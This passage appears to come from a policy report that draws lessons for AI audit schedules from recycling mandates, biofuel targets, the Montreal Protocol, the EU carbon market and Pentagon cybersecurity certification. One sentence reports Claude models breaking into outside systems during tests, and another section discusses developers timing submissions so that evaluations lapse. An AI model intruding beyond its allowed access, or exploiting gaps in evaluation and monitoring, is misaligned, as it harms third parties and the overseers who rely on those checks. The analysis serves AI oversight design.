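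### New Jersey's postponement

New Jersey's recycled-content law took effect in January 2022 and exempted food packaging from its minimums for five years. In September 2026, four and a half months before the exemption ended, the state's environmental regulator extended it to the end of 2029. Packaging World's *N.J. Extends Food-Contact Packaging Exemption to Minimum Content Law to 2029* reports that the regulator did so because too little food-grade recycled plastic was available and many manufacturers could not have complied. The regulator expects better supply by 2030 but has kept the right to extend the exemption again.

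The recyclers' trade association disputed this. It was "deeply disappointed" and worried about stranded recycling plants, according to *New Jersey delays PCR requirements for food-contact packaging to 2030* (Heffernan, 2026). In Resource Recycling (2026), Edward Kosior argued that such uncertainty discourages investment and could destroy existing capacity, which risks making the excuse for the delay "permanently true". Recyclers profit from strict mandates, but the mechanism is plausible. A manufacturer told Packaging World that it would go ahead with products that already had a plan and take three more years over the difficult ones. Recyclers most needed a customer for those difficult products.

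The state could instead have granted waivers to individual manufacturers. Under *Waivers, criteria* (New Jersey Revised Statutes, 2023), a manufacturer can get a waiver if it proves, and the regulator finds in writing, that compliance is technologically infeasible or would break food safety rules. Individual waivers would have kept the duty in place for companies that could meet it, but they would have taken many staff hours, and a blanket extension is simpler if most companies cannot comply. In May the state had given one-year conditional approval for a new source of supply, polypropylene that PureCycle recovers by dissolving old plastic, to count towards the minimums (Smith, 2026, *NJ qualifies PureCycle PP for minimum PCR law*). It then removed the food-packaging deadline before that year was up.

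The recycling industry can have a shortage and a surplus at the same time. New Jersey had too little food-grade recycled plastic, while Bailey (2025), in slides for the recyclers' association, reports that Europe has lost about a million tonnes of recycling capacity since 2023. Bailey blames weak demand, imports, cheap new plastic and high energy costs. A plant that turns old bottles into carpet fibre cannot supply a yogurt maker with food-grade plastic, just as a firm that certifies office procedures cannot test an AI model for bioweapons capabilities.

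### Europe's "whichever is later"

The European Union has required PET drinks bottles to average 25 percent recycled plastic since 2025, and the minimum rises to 30 percent for all plastic drinks bottles in 2030. According to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a newer regulation sets minimums for plastic packaging generally, with certain exceptions. The Commission can adjust the percentages if recycled plastic is too scarce or too expensive.

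The same regulation also provides some relief automatically. Labels that state a recycled share must follow a common format from 12 August 2028 or 24 months after the European Commission's detailed rules enter into force, "whichever is the latest". The Commission's deadline for those rules was 12 August 2026, and it was still preparing them in the spring. If they entered into force on 1 March 2027, the labelling duty would start on 1 March 2029. Companies get an extra day for each day the Commission is late, and nobody has to apply for the extension or defend it.

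"Whichever is later" sets no final date by which the rule must apply, unlike the abandoned trigger for high-risk AI. That may be acceptable for a label, but an AI audit duty written this way could be delayed indefinitely by the lack of a test standard.

### Proving what the plastic contains

An inspector cannot easily tell from a finished bottle how much of it is recycled, so regulators rely on chain-of-custody records, in which each business writes down what it bought, from whom, and what it sold. California requires reports from the companies that collect old bottles, make recycled plastic and fill new bottles, so CalRecycle, the state's recycling agency, can compare the totals. If recyclers sold 100 million pounds of bottle-grade plastic and bottlers claimed to have used 130 million, at least 30 million pounds of the claimed plastic came from somewhere else or never existed.

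Bottlers file their reports under penalty of perjury and must keep the documents for five years, and the agency may audit them. Errors still get published. The 2025 data, which CalRecycle was still reviewing, list Nestlé USA with 3.65 billion pounds of plastic, which is almost certainly a mistake because it is more than 25 times the total for Niagara, the state's largest bottler a year earlier. Stremicks Heritage Foods went from 35.8 million pounds of entirely new plastic in 2024 to 2.7 million pounds of entirely recycled plastic in 2025. The company may have made a remarkable switch or filled in the form wrongly, and only an audit could determine which.

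Mass balance is a more contentious method. Some plants break old plastic down into chemicals and mix these with fossil feedstock, so nobody can trace the recycled part afterward. Suppose a plant makes 100 tonnes of plastic from 10 tonnes of recycled feedstock and 90 tonnes of fossil feedstock. Every tonne is about 10 percent recycled. Under mass balance, the company may be able to sell 10 tonnes as fully recycled and the other 90 as new. The total is correct, but a bottle sold as 100 percent recycled may be mostly fossil plastic.

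California's legislature passed AB 2253, a bill on recycled-content claims, in 2026. Supporters said it would address greenwashing, while opponents said it demonised mass-balance accounting, according to Resource Recycling. The governor vetoed it in September so as not to "unduly burden manufacturers and suppliers" (Rachal, 2026, *Newsom vetoes recycled content claims bill, blaming ‘economic headwinds’*).

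Imports lengthen the paper trail. An importer of packaged goods into the EU must check that the foreign manufacturer carried out the conformity assessment, keep the declaration for five years if the packaging is single-use, and produce the documents on request. This gives the authority a company within its jurisdiction to inspect, but a complete file does not prove that a recycler on another continent told the truth.

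New Jersey accepts weaker proof in one respect by letting a company apply its national recycled-content percentage to the state. According to NJDEP, the state's environmental regulator, the company must explain its method and document that it cannot feasibly produce figures for New Jersey alone. This saves work, but a company could send the bottles with the most recycled content to other states, and the figures would not show it.

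### The fuel that did not arrive

In 2007, the US Congress set yearly targets to force the production of cellulosic biofuel, which is made from switchgrass, farm waste and other fibrous plant matter instead of corn kernels. No one was producing it at commercial scale at the time. The targets rose from 100 million gallons for 2010 to 16 billion for 2022. Even if producers had met the 2010 target, they would have had to increase production by about 53 percent a year for twelve years to meet the 2022 one.

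Congress planned for a shortfall. Each November, EPA had to project the next year's production and, if the projection was below the target, lower the requirement to match. The table gives the first three years in millions of gallons. The targets are in ethanol-equivalent gallons, a slightly different unit from the other figures.

| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target in the statute | 100 | 250 | 500 |
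| Estimate by the Energy Information Administration | 5.0 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| EPA's projection | 5.0 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| Actual production | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

The last figure is about 22,000 gallons, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *DC Circuit issues mixed ruling on biofuels targets* (2013). EPA had cut the 2012 target by about 98 percent, but the reduced target was still too high by a factor of nearly 400.

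In years when it lowered the target, EPA also sold waiver credits, which refiners could buy in place of the missing fuel. The statute set the price per gallon at 25 cents or $3 minus the wholesale price of gasoline, whichever was higher, adjusted for inflation. With gasoline at $2.20, a credit would cost 80 cents before the adjustment. The American Petroleum Institute, which represents the oil industry, complained that refiners had to buy credits for "phantom gallons" and took EPA to court over the 2012 projection.

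The institute won on the main point. EPA had said that its projection balanced uncertainty against the aim of promoting growth in the industry. Judge Williams (2013), in *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency*, held that Congress had asked for a prediction of what would happen, so EPA could not deliberately err on the high side. EPA's failed projection for 2011 also counted against the agency, because a forecasting method is harder to defend after its forecasts have been wrong.

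Williams also explained why this was not technology-forcing in the usual sense, summarizing the message as "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers." In earlier cases, the pressure fell on an industry that could do something about it. Here EPA put the pressure on refiners, while the fuel makers had the expertise, the plants and the hope of profit.

A neutral forecast still doesn't protect refiners from shortage. Suppose a new plant has an 80 percent chance of producing nothing next year and a 20 percent chance of producing 10 million gallons. A forecast of 2 million gallons, the expected output, is neutral in the court's sense because the possible errors on each side balance when weighted by their probability. If EPA required that amount, refiners would have an 80 percent chance of falling short. They could carry a deficit into the next year, but as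 Williams noted, a refiner short in 2010 would have found no fuel in 2011 either.

EPA also had a reasonable worry that if it forecast no fuel, it would require none, and investors would then have no reason to build the plant that would prove the forecast wrong. The ruling leaves room for Congress to announce an ambitious target years ahead to attract investors, while the agency uses a separate, unbiased forecast to decide whom to penalise next year.

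The court did let EPA keep the broader target for advanced biofuels, because imported sugarcane ethanol and biodiesel could plausibly make up for the missing cellulosic fuel. EPA later widened the definition of cellulosic fuel, and landfill gas eventually supplied most of it. Even so, EPA cut the 2022 cellulosic requirement from 16 billion gallons to 630 million, about 4 percent of the original.

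### What each kind of relief does to investment

| Relief | Example | Effect on those who might build capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the step | EPA's yearly cuts | Some demand survives, but less than the law promised |
| Postpone it | New Jersey food packaging | Demand disappears for years, and early investors lose most |
| Sell credits, or let companies pay a fine | Biofuel credits, California's 20 cents a pound | A fixed reward survives for each unit supplied, with a ceiling on it |
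| Exempt small firms | California's limit of 16 million containers | Little, if large firms buy most of the supply |
| Accept weaker proof | New Jersey's national averages | Demand for the material survives, demand for checking it falls |

Whether a state lowers or postpones a step during a shortage can decide whether anyone builds. Promising that relief will be partial can encourage more investment than promising that it will be rare. Suppose a recycling plant costs $100 million and would bring in $150 million if the requirement holds, but only $40 million if the state postpones it. The investor breaks even when the chance that the requirement holds is (100 − 40) / (150 − 40), or about 55 percent. If the state would lower the step instead, and the plant would still bring in $90 million, the investor breaks even when the chance that the full requirement holds is only (100 − 90) / (150 − 90),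 or about 17 percent.

Some exemptions are permanent, such as New Jersey's for infant formula. They resemble the essential-use exemptions in the phase-down of ozone-depleting gases, and they do little damage as long as the exempt group is small and has good reason to be exempt.

Credits suit plastic and fuel better than they would suit AI. One tonne of recycled plastic does about as much good as another, so a company can offset a bottle that has too little recycled content with one that has extra, or pay for recycling elsewhere. But if a developer audits four harmless models and pays a fee instead of auditing a dangerous fifth, it has done little to reduce the danger. An AI schedule should therefore apply to each model that meets the threshold, not to a company's average.

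Accepting weaker proof would also do more damage in AI, because a bottler that uses national averages still has to buy recycled plastic, while a regulator that accepts developers' own test results when auditors are scarce removes the demand that would build the supply of auditors. Lowering the step would do less harm, because auditors would keep working and learning. For example, a regulator short of staff could require an outside audit of cyber and biological risks this year and leave the other subjects until next year.

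### If the evaluator is late, may the model ship?

In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal AI law that would require the most capable models to be evaluated before public release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would conduct the evaluations, and the requirement would take effect once CAISI had enough expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model. If it missed its deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

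In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line markup of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that the evaluation binds developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to perform it, so the rule is weakest when the agency is busiest. A draft House bill implies funding of roughly $100 million a year, and Khan expects the agency to run short of expert staff, whom AI companies can pay more, rather than computing power.

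Suppose CAISI has three teams, each evaluation takes one team four weeks, and the deadline is eight weeks. The teams can finish six evaluations in that time, so if developers submit nine models at once, three reach the deadline untested and may ship anyway. Coverage falls to 67 percent, from 100 percent when developers submit only six, even though the statute hasn't changed. A developer with a doubtful model might therefore prefer to submit it in a busy month.

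OpenAI can defend its default on the grounds that developers who had to wait however long CAISI took would suffer for someone else's failure, which is what the court objected to in the biofuel case. A government could also hold back a model indefinitely by underfunding the evaluator. But developers have some control that refiners lacked. Refiners could do nothing to increase the supply of switchgrass fuel, whereas developers can speed up an evaluation by granting access early, lending computing power and answering questions promptly.

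The default also affects whether developers want CAISI to be well funded. Every developer in a hurry benefits from a short-staffed agency if they may proceed when an evaluation is late, but if they must wait, they have a strong reason to lobby for more funding. This effect on CAISI's budget might matter more than any single late decision.

Khan suggests either funding CAISI to match its workload or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. An extension is the better default, but the statute needs to say what happens if CAISI misses the second deadline too. It could allow one extension of, say, 30 days, during which the developer could offer the model only to a limited group of vetted users. If CAISI still had not finished, wider release could depend on a narrower test by an accredited private auditor, with the full evaluation to follow. The review period should start only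 when the developer has provided complete access, so that CAISI is not blamed for delays the developer causes.

Eight days after OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that fail. Khan describes this as a sharply different answer. The proposal still needs a default, because a power to block models that fail does not settle what happens to a model that nobody has finished testing.

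Whatever the default, CAISI should publish a forecast of how many evaluations it can complete in the coming year. The 2013 ruling is a good guide for this forecast, which should aim to be accurate, not to impress Congress or encourage recruitment. Each year, CAISI should compare the forecast with the number of evaluations it completed. If it forecasts 36 evaluations and developers expect to submit 50, the legislature has a year's notice to hire more staff or narrow the tests before the first model reaches its deadline unexamined.

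## Reviewing the schedule: the phase-downs of ozone-depleting gases and carbon emissions

An annual forecast of audits is useful only if someone can change the schedule in response, and passing a new law each time is slow. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on gases that damage the ozone layer, lets governments tighten its limits by a vote that binds all of them within months. In the European Union's carbon market, the cap on emissions falls automatically each year, but changing the rate takes new legislation.

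### From a 50 percent cut to a ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled refrigerators, propelled sprays and filled insulating foam. In the upper atmosphere they release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The original treaty text, in *Article 2* from the Ozone Secretariat (the UN office that administers the treaty), froze each country's consumption at its 1986 level, then required cuts to 20 percent below that level from July 1993 and 50 percent below it from July 1998. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, and governments report it themselves.

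The 50 percent step would apply unless two-thirds of the countries voting, together responsible for at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. The countries that wanted to stop the step, rather than those that supported it, therefore had to assemble a large majority.

Nobody used that clause, because governments replaced the step with stricter ones at meetings in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992. The table shows the limits at the end of each year as a share of 1986 consumption. Developing countries had later dates.

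| Year | Treaty of 1987 | After London | After Copenhagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 1994 | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0 |
| 1998 | 50% | 15% | 0 |
| 2000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

From 1993 to 1999, the original schedule would have allowed a country to consume a total of 5.25 times its 1986 amount. The London revision reduced that total to 3.45 times and the Copenhagen revision to 1.5 times, apart from exemptions. The London revision was looser at first because it dropped the 1993 cut, but its later cuts were much deeper.

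In London, governments also agreed to review the situation in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule" (Ozone Secretariat, *Annex I*, 1990). By then the science had become more alarming. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report Of The Seventh Meeting Of The Open-Ended Working Group* (1992) describes findings of ozone loss over northern Europe and parts of North America and Australia at levels similar to those over the Antarctic. Four months after that meeting, governments brought the ban forward from 2000 to 1996 (Ozone Secretariat, *Annex I*, 1992).

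### Adjustments and amendments

Governments could act this quickly because the treaty separates adjustments from amendments. An adjustment changes the limits or dates for a gas that the treaty already covers. Under the current rules in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, governments must receive a proposal at least six months before they vote on it, and they must try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt it, provided that this includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. The adjustment takes effect six months after official notice, unless the decision sets another date. It binds every party, including those that voted against it, and national parliaments don't have to ratify it.

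Adding a new gas takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The London meeting adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1991). The European Community did not approve the amendment until nine months later, through the Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (1991).

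A legislature could divide an AI audit law similarly. The regulator could change how often audits take place or how many planted defects auditors must find, within limits set by the statute. Adding a new duty, such as the duty to obtain a licence before training models, would still require a vote of the legislature.

### The panels that inform the vote

Governments can adjust the limits only on the basis of expert assessments. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 6* requires an assessment at least every four years from 1990, and expert panels must be convened at least a year before each one. One panel covers the science of the ozone layer, and another covers the environmental effects of ozone loss. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel studies whether substitutes exist and what they cost. It also reports every year on technical progress under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/13* of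 1992.

Using separate panels keeps the assessment of the danger independent of what industry can do about it. A single body might play down a risk because it saw no affordable remedy. For AI, one panel could judge how dangerous models are becoming while another judged what auditors can reliably check. The regulator would have to explain its decision if the danger was growing faster than the auditors' abilities.

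### Why the substitutes arrived

DuPont, the largest CFC producer, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when stricter regulation began to seem unlikely. The candidates would have cost more, so a company that switched alone risked losing customers to competitors that still used CFCs. The treaty removed much of that risk by shrinking everyone's supply on known dates. The switch was also easier because different industries could use different replacements. Some refrigerator makers switched to other gases, while many electronics makers found they could clean circuit boards with water-based products.

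Chemists already had promising substitutes for ozone-depleting gases before the deadlines applied, much as the catalytic converter was already a promising technology before its own deadlines. The Montreal Protocol is therefore good evidence that a tightening schedule can bring a known alternative to market, but weaker evidence that such a schedule could produce a test for hidden objectives in AI models.

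One group of substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), does not damage ozone but warms the climate. Governments asked the technology panel to assess the global-warming effects of substitutes as early as 1992, but did not agree to limit HFCs until 2016. Reviewers can identify a side effect long before anyone acts on it, especially if acting requires an amendment.

### Exemptions, money and later dates

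The Copenhagen ban exempted essential uses. To qualify under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, a use had to be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and have no acceptable and affordable substitute. Even then, a country could produce new CFCs only if it had taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the use and could not get enough from existing stocks.

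Countries had to nominate a use for exemption at least nine months before the meeting that would decide on it, or six months for halons, a related group of gases used in fire extinguishers. The technology panel had to report three months before the meeting. Its later reports also had to consider which earlier exemptions should end, which mattered for asthma inhalers that used CFCs as a propellant. In 2013 the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol noted that these inhalers would not count as essential if feasible alternatives were available.

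New Jersey's food-packaging exemption covered a whole category and then continued for another three years. Under the ozone procedure, by contrast, anyone who wants an exemption must justify it and show what they have done to reduce their need for it. A developer that wants to keep a model out of an audit could face similar conditions, including an annual check that the reason still applies.

Developing countries received extra time and financial help. In 1995 the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol confirmed that they could meet the London limits ten years later than other countries, which meant ending CFC consumption by 2010, and did not have to follow the faster Copenhagen schedule. A Multilateral Fund pays for much of their transition. The Ozone Secretariat reported that governments agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million unspent from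 earlier periods.

The Kigali Amendment, the 2016 agreement on HFCs, also set different phase-down dates for different groups of countries. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) gives the schedule for cutting production and consumption relative to each group's baseline.

| Countries | Limits begin | Final cut |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
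| A second developing group, including India | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

By October 2026, a decade after the agreement, 175 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment. HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year in 2016, but world consumption and production peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Almost all countries met their first targets. However, the new limits did not bind the 23 parties that had not ratified, whereas an adjustment would have bound them automatically.

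Later deadlines suit AI audits less well than refrigerant phase-outs. A small country that phases out refrigerants late adds a little to global emissions, but a developer with a late audit deadline could train one of the most dangerous models before then. Public funding for auditors would probably be a better way to help a newcomer than a long delay.

### How scientists caught the missing CFC-11

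All these limits depend on what governments report, and the reports for CFC-11, a gas that was common in insulating foam, were badly wrong. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006, but Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used measurements from remote stations to show that someone was probably still making it.

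The reasoning resembles working out how much water is running into a leaking bath. Chemical reactions in the upper atmosphere destroy CFC-11 at a roughly known rate, so:

Emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the amount in the air

In round numbers, suppose the atmosphere destroys 100,000 tonnes of a gas in a year, but the amount in the air falls by only 50,000 tonnes. Emissions that year must have been 50,000 tonnes. If the fall slows to 35,000 tonnes a year while destruction stays the same, emissions must have risen to 65,000 tonnes.

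Montzka and colleagues found that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012 and about half as fast after that. They estimated that emissions rose from about 54,000 tonnes a year to 67,000 in 2014 to 2016, an increase of about 25 percent (13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000).

Changes in air circulation could have caused some of the slowdown, and in the team's more detailed models they accounted for as much as half of the estimated 13,000-tonne increase. That would leave as little as 6,500 tonnes, not much more than the 5,000-tonne uncertainty, so the global total alone would have been a fairly weak basis for accusing anyone.

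Other measurements strengthened the case. The concentration gap between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by half, which suggested new emissions in the north. After 2012, CFC-11 levels at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii began to rise and fall with those of industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia. Old foam still leaks CFC-11, but the leakage rate would have had to double in fifteen years to explain the figures, so unreported production was more likely.

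Researchers needed stations closer to the source to locate it. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used air measurements from South Korea and Japan and models of how the wind had carried the gas. They estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. They could not say with confidence where the rest came from, partly because so few stations cover other regions.

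Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants, and CFC-11 emissions fell quickly. NOAA (2021), the US agency that runs much of the monitoring, reported that global emissions fell 26 percent between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below their level before the rise, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021). The timing suggests that exposing the illegal production helped, but the measurements cannot show how much of the drop came from enforcement.

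An outside check can therefore catch a violation that every official report has missed. But about five years passed between the start of the rise and the first paper on it, and the network of stations still has gaps. In November 2026, governments could not agree on how to run additional stations and adopted no decision.

A newer discrepancy, in emissions of HFC-23, remains unresolved. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making a common refrigerant. The treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel found that emissions inferred from atmospheric measurements exceeded reported emissions by 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes in 2023, about the same gap as in 2022. Governments responded this November by encouraging countries to share data voluntarily and asking for more analysis. The measurements were good evidence of a problem, but no rule required anyone to act on them.

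### Europe's carbon cap

The EU Emissions Trading System, launched in 2005, limits the emissions of power stations, factories and some flights. The EU issues a fixed number of allowances, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent, and companies can trade them.

The first period, from 2005 to 2007, was a trial. Governments set the caps before they had verified data on each plant's emissions, so they relied heavily on estimates from companies that had reason to overestimate. The first verified figures, published in spring 2006, showed that companies had more allowances than emissions. The price fell by more than half within weeks and was close to zero by the end of 2007, because companies could not carry spare allowances into the next period. The Commission then used the verified figures to cut the caps that governments proposed for 2008 to 2012.

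An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it based its first detection target on developers' or auditors' own estimates of what they can achieve. It would be safer to require audits from the start, use the first round of planted defects to establish a baseline, and only then set a minimum detection rate.

The cap now falls each year by a percentage known as the linear reduction factor. This percentage applies to a fixed historical baseline, not to the previous year's cap, so the cap falls by the same number of allowances each year until the factor changes. Dwyer's *Q&A* (2026), a guide for the news site Carbon Brief, gives the past and agreed factors. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) adds those the Commission proposed in July.

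| Years | Annual reduction | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2020 | 1.7% | In force at the time |
| 2021–2023 | 2.2% | In force at the time |
| 2024–2027 | 4.3% | In force |
| 2028–2030 | 4.4% | Agreed |
| 2031–2035 | 3.7% | Proposed |
| 2036–2040 | 1.7% | Proposed |

The proposal would slow the schedule after years of acceleration. Suppose the baseline is 100 and the cap has reached 40 by 2030. At the current rate of 4.4 a year, the cap would be almost zero in 2039. Under the Commission's plan, it would fall by 3.7 a year for five years and then by 1.7 a year for five years, reaching 13 in 2040. The cap would still fall every year, but companies would get more allowances in total than at the current rate.

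The European Commission argues that the present rate was designed to meet the EU's 2030 climate target, and that a cap of zero around 2040 would go beyond what EU climate law requires. This argument has some merit, because the legal target for 2040 is a 90 percent cut across the whole economy. But the proposal also followed heavy lobbying. According to Dwyer, ten countries in March called the system an "existential risk" to key industries, and Italy had earlier asked to suspend it. WWF estimates that the changes would allow another 2 billion tonnes of emissions. *Out of balance*, by the German research group Oeko-Institut, warns that a higher cap could weaken the carbon price and reinforce dependence on fossil fuels.

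In December 2026 the European Parliament's environment committee voted 54 to 31 for a slightly stricter path, with annual reductions of 3.8 percent in 2031 to 2033, 3.7 percent in 2034 and 2035, 2.7 percent in 2036 to 2038 and 1.7 percent in 2039 and 2040, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back stricter carbon trading rules, split with Commission's vision for 2030* (2026). On the same illustrative scale, that would leave a cap of 9.7 in 2040 instead of 13, though neither path is law yet.

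ICAP, a forum of governments with carbon markets, explains that EU law requires regular reviews of the system. But each new factor still takes full legislation. A smaller mechanism, a reserve, works by formula. Since 2019, it has withdrawn some allowances from later auctions when the market has had too many unused ones, without a new vote. Changing the formula does require legislation, and the Commission wants to halve the rate of withdrawal from 24 to 12 percent, starting in 2028.

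### A review procedure for AI audits

The two schemes suggest a review procedure with a fast route for tightening and a slower one for relaxing.

| | Montreal Protocol | EU carbon market | A possible rule for AI audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Expert panels | The Commission | A technical panel separate from developers and auditors |
| How often | At least every four years, with annual reports on technology | When the law requires a review | Every year, and after a serious incident |
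| What tightens the limit | Consensus or a two-thirds vote | An annual reduction already in law | The next step applies automatically |
| What relaxes it | Essential-use exemptions, or possibly an adjustment | New legislation | A published finding and a large majority, for a fixed time |

A four-year cycle would be much too slow for AI. An ordinary adjustment takes at least a year, with six months' notice before the vote and six months after it, which is also long. An AI regulator could perhaps publish a proposal 60 days before deciding and apply the change 90 days after the decision. Auditors could adapt to a modest change that quickly, but they could not double their staff, so larger steps would still have to be announced further ahead.

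The default matters greatly when experts disagree. Suppose a seven-member board votes on the next step, needs at least five votes to change the default, and each member is equally likely to vote either way. The chance of five or more votes for a given side is (21 + 7 + 1) / 128, or about 23 percent. A step that applies unless five members vote to stop it therefore goes ahead about 77 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for a step that needs five votes in favour. Real members would not vote independently, but the Montreal Protocol used this asymmetry effectively in its original 50 percent step.

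The board should still be able to lower requirements when auditors run short. It could lower a step for six months if the technical panel found a specific shortage and stated what would end it. After six months, the higher requirement would return without a vote, so a developer could not extend the relief just by persuading the board to postpone its next meeting.

### What could play the part of the atmosphere

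CFC-11 measurements were hard to evade because anyone who released the gas put it into air that scientists elsewhere could sample without permission. By contrast, most evidence about frontier AI comes from inside the companies, even when an outside auditor collects it.

Electricity use may be the closest equivalent for undisclosed training runs. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in Illinois, would take about 69 million chip-hours and 97 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Over 90 days, it would draw a steady 45 megawatts, enough for a power company to notice. A regulator could compare utility records with the computing that a developer reports, and check the number of chips against sellers' records.

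The comparison would set an upper limit on how much training could have taken place, but it would not show what the chips were doing. A data centre that draws a gigawatt could use those 97 gigawatt-hours in about four days, and the same electricity could have gone to serving ordinary customers. Some data centres also generate their own power. As with the global CFC-11 total, a suspicious figure would justify a closer look before anyone made an accusation. That closer look would require access to the company's computing logs.

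Independent researchers can buy ordinary access to released models and look for dangerous behaviour. Organisations harmed by a model can also report the harm. When Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, the affected organisations might have had evidence of the intrusions that did not depend on Anthropic's search of its transcripts. A public reporting office could collect such evidence and compare it with what developers disclose, though it would miss intrusions that victims never noticed.

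None of this applies to a model that a company uses only internally and that has done no visible harm. At present, there seems to be no way to check such a model for hidden objectives from outside, as measuring the atmosphere does for emissions. That makes guaranteed access for auditors more important, because nobody outside the company can check their findings by other means.

Where an outside measurement exists, the law should state in advance what happens if it disagrees with a company's report, to avoid a stalemate like the one over HFC-23. For example, if electricity records implied 30 percent more computing than a developer had disclosed, the developer could have 30 days to explain the difference, after which an auditor would inspect its logs at the developer's expense.

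## Building the supply of auditors before the deadline

An auditor can inspect a developer's logs at 30 days' notice only if someone has already hired and trained them. In principle, a fixed date for compulsory audits gives audit firms a reason to start hiring before they have clients. The US Department of Defense set such a date for checks on its suppliers' cybersecurity, then suspended the requirement four months before it was due to take effect.

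### The Pentagon's four phases

Since 2017, defence contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information have had to follow a federal security standard, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington research centre CSIS. For years the Department of Defense mostly relied on contractors to report their own compliance. When its inspector general examined ten research contractors in 2022, all ten were in violation.

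DoD created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check such claims, and simplified it in 2024 after complaints about cost and complexity. The programme has three levels, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO. At Level 1, companies with basic contract information assess themselves every year against 15 requirements. Level 2 covers more sensitive information and has 110 requirements. If that information is defence-related, an outside organisation must assess the company every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the most critical information, and a government team assesses the company.

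DoD planned to introduce the levels in four phases:

| Phase | Start | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| I | 10 November 2025 | Contractors assess themselves |
| II | 10 November 2026 | Many Level 2 contractors need an outside assessment |
| III | November 2027 | Level 3 government assessments begin |
| IV | November 2028 | CMMC applies to all covered contracts |

Most of this schedule demanded stronger proof of compliance without adding new requirements. The 110 requirements already applied to anyone with sensitive information, and Phase II would only have changed who checked compliance. CMMC is therefore an unusually close precedent for an AI schedule that begins with developers' own statements and later requires outside audits.

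Private firms would do the Phase II assessments. The Cyber AB, a nonprofit, authorises each firm only after the firm passes a government assessment of its own security. By December 2025 The Cyber AB had authorised 92 firms, another 28 were partway through the process, and 633 people held the assessor's certificate. About 80,000 contractors needed Level 2 certification, according to Smith (2026), in *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*.

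### How far 633 assessors would go

In its replies to public comments on the programme's paperwork, DoD estimated 10,942 Level 2 certification assessments a year, which one commenter thought inconsistent with the proposed rule. Assessing 80,000 contractors on a three-year cycle would require about 26,700 a year, well above DoD's estimate. Each assessment requires at least three certified assessors, so there are roughly a third as many teams as assessors.

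| Assessors | Team size | Teams | Assessments per team for 10,942 a year | For 26,700 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 633 (December 2025) | 3 | 211 | 52 | 127 |
| 1,100 (August 2026) | 3 | 367 | 30 | 73 |
| 1,100 | 2 | 550 | 20 | 49 |

In late 2025, every team would have had to finish an assessment each week to meet even the lower estimate. The table is crude, because an assessor who only reviews quality can serve several teams and others may spend much of their time advising contractors, but the gap is too large for these details to close.

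In March 2026 GAO warned that DoD had not documented what it would do if private assessors could not meet demand. Officials had replied that such factors were outside the department's control, and that senior staff could waive the assessments if necessary. GAO found this inadequate because the waiver policy did not suit some contracts involving companies with security clearances, and frequent waivers would defeat the purpose of the assessments. DoD accepted the recommendation to plan for a shortage, but four months later it suspended the assessment requirement.

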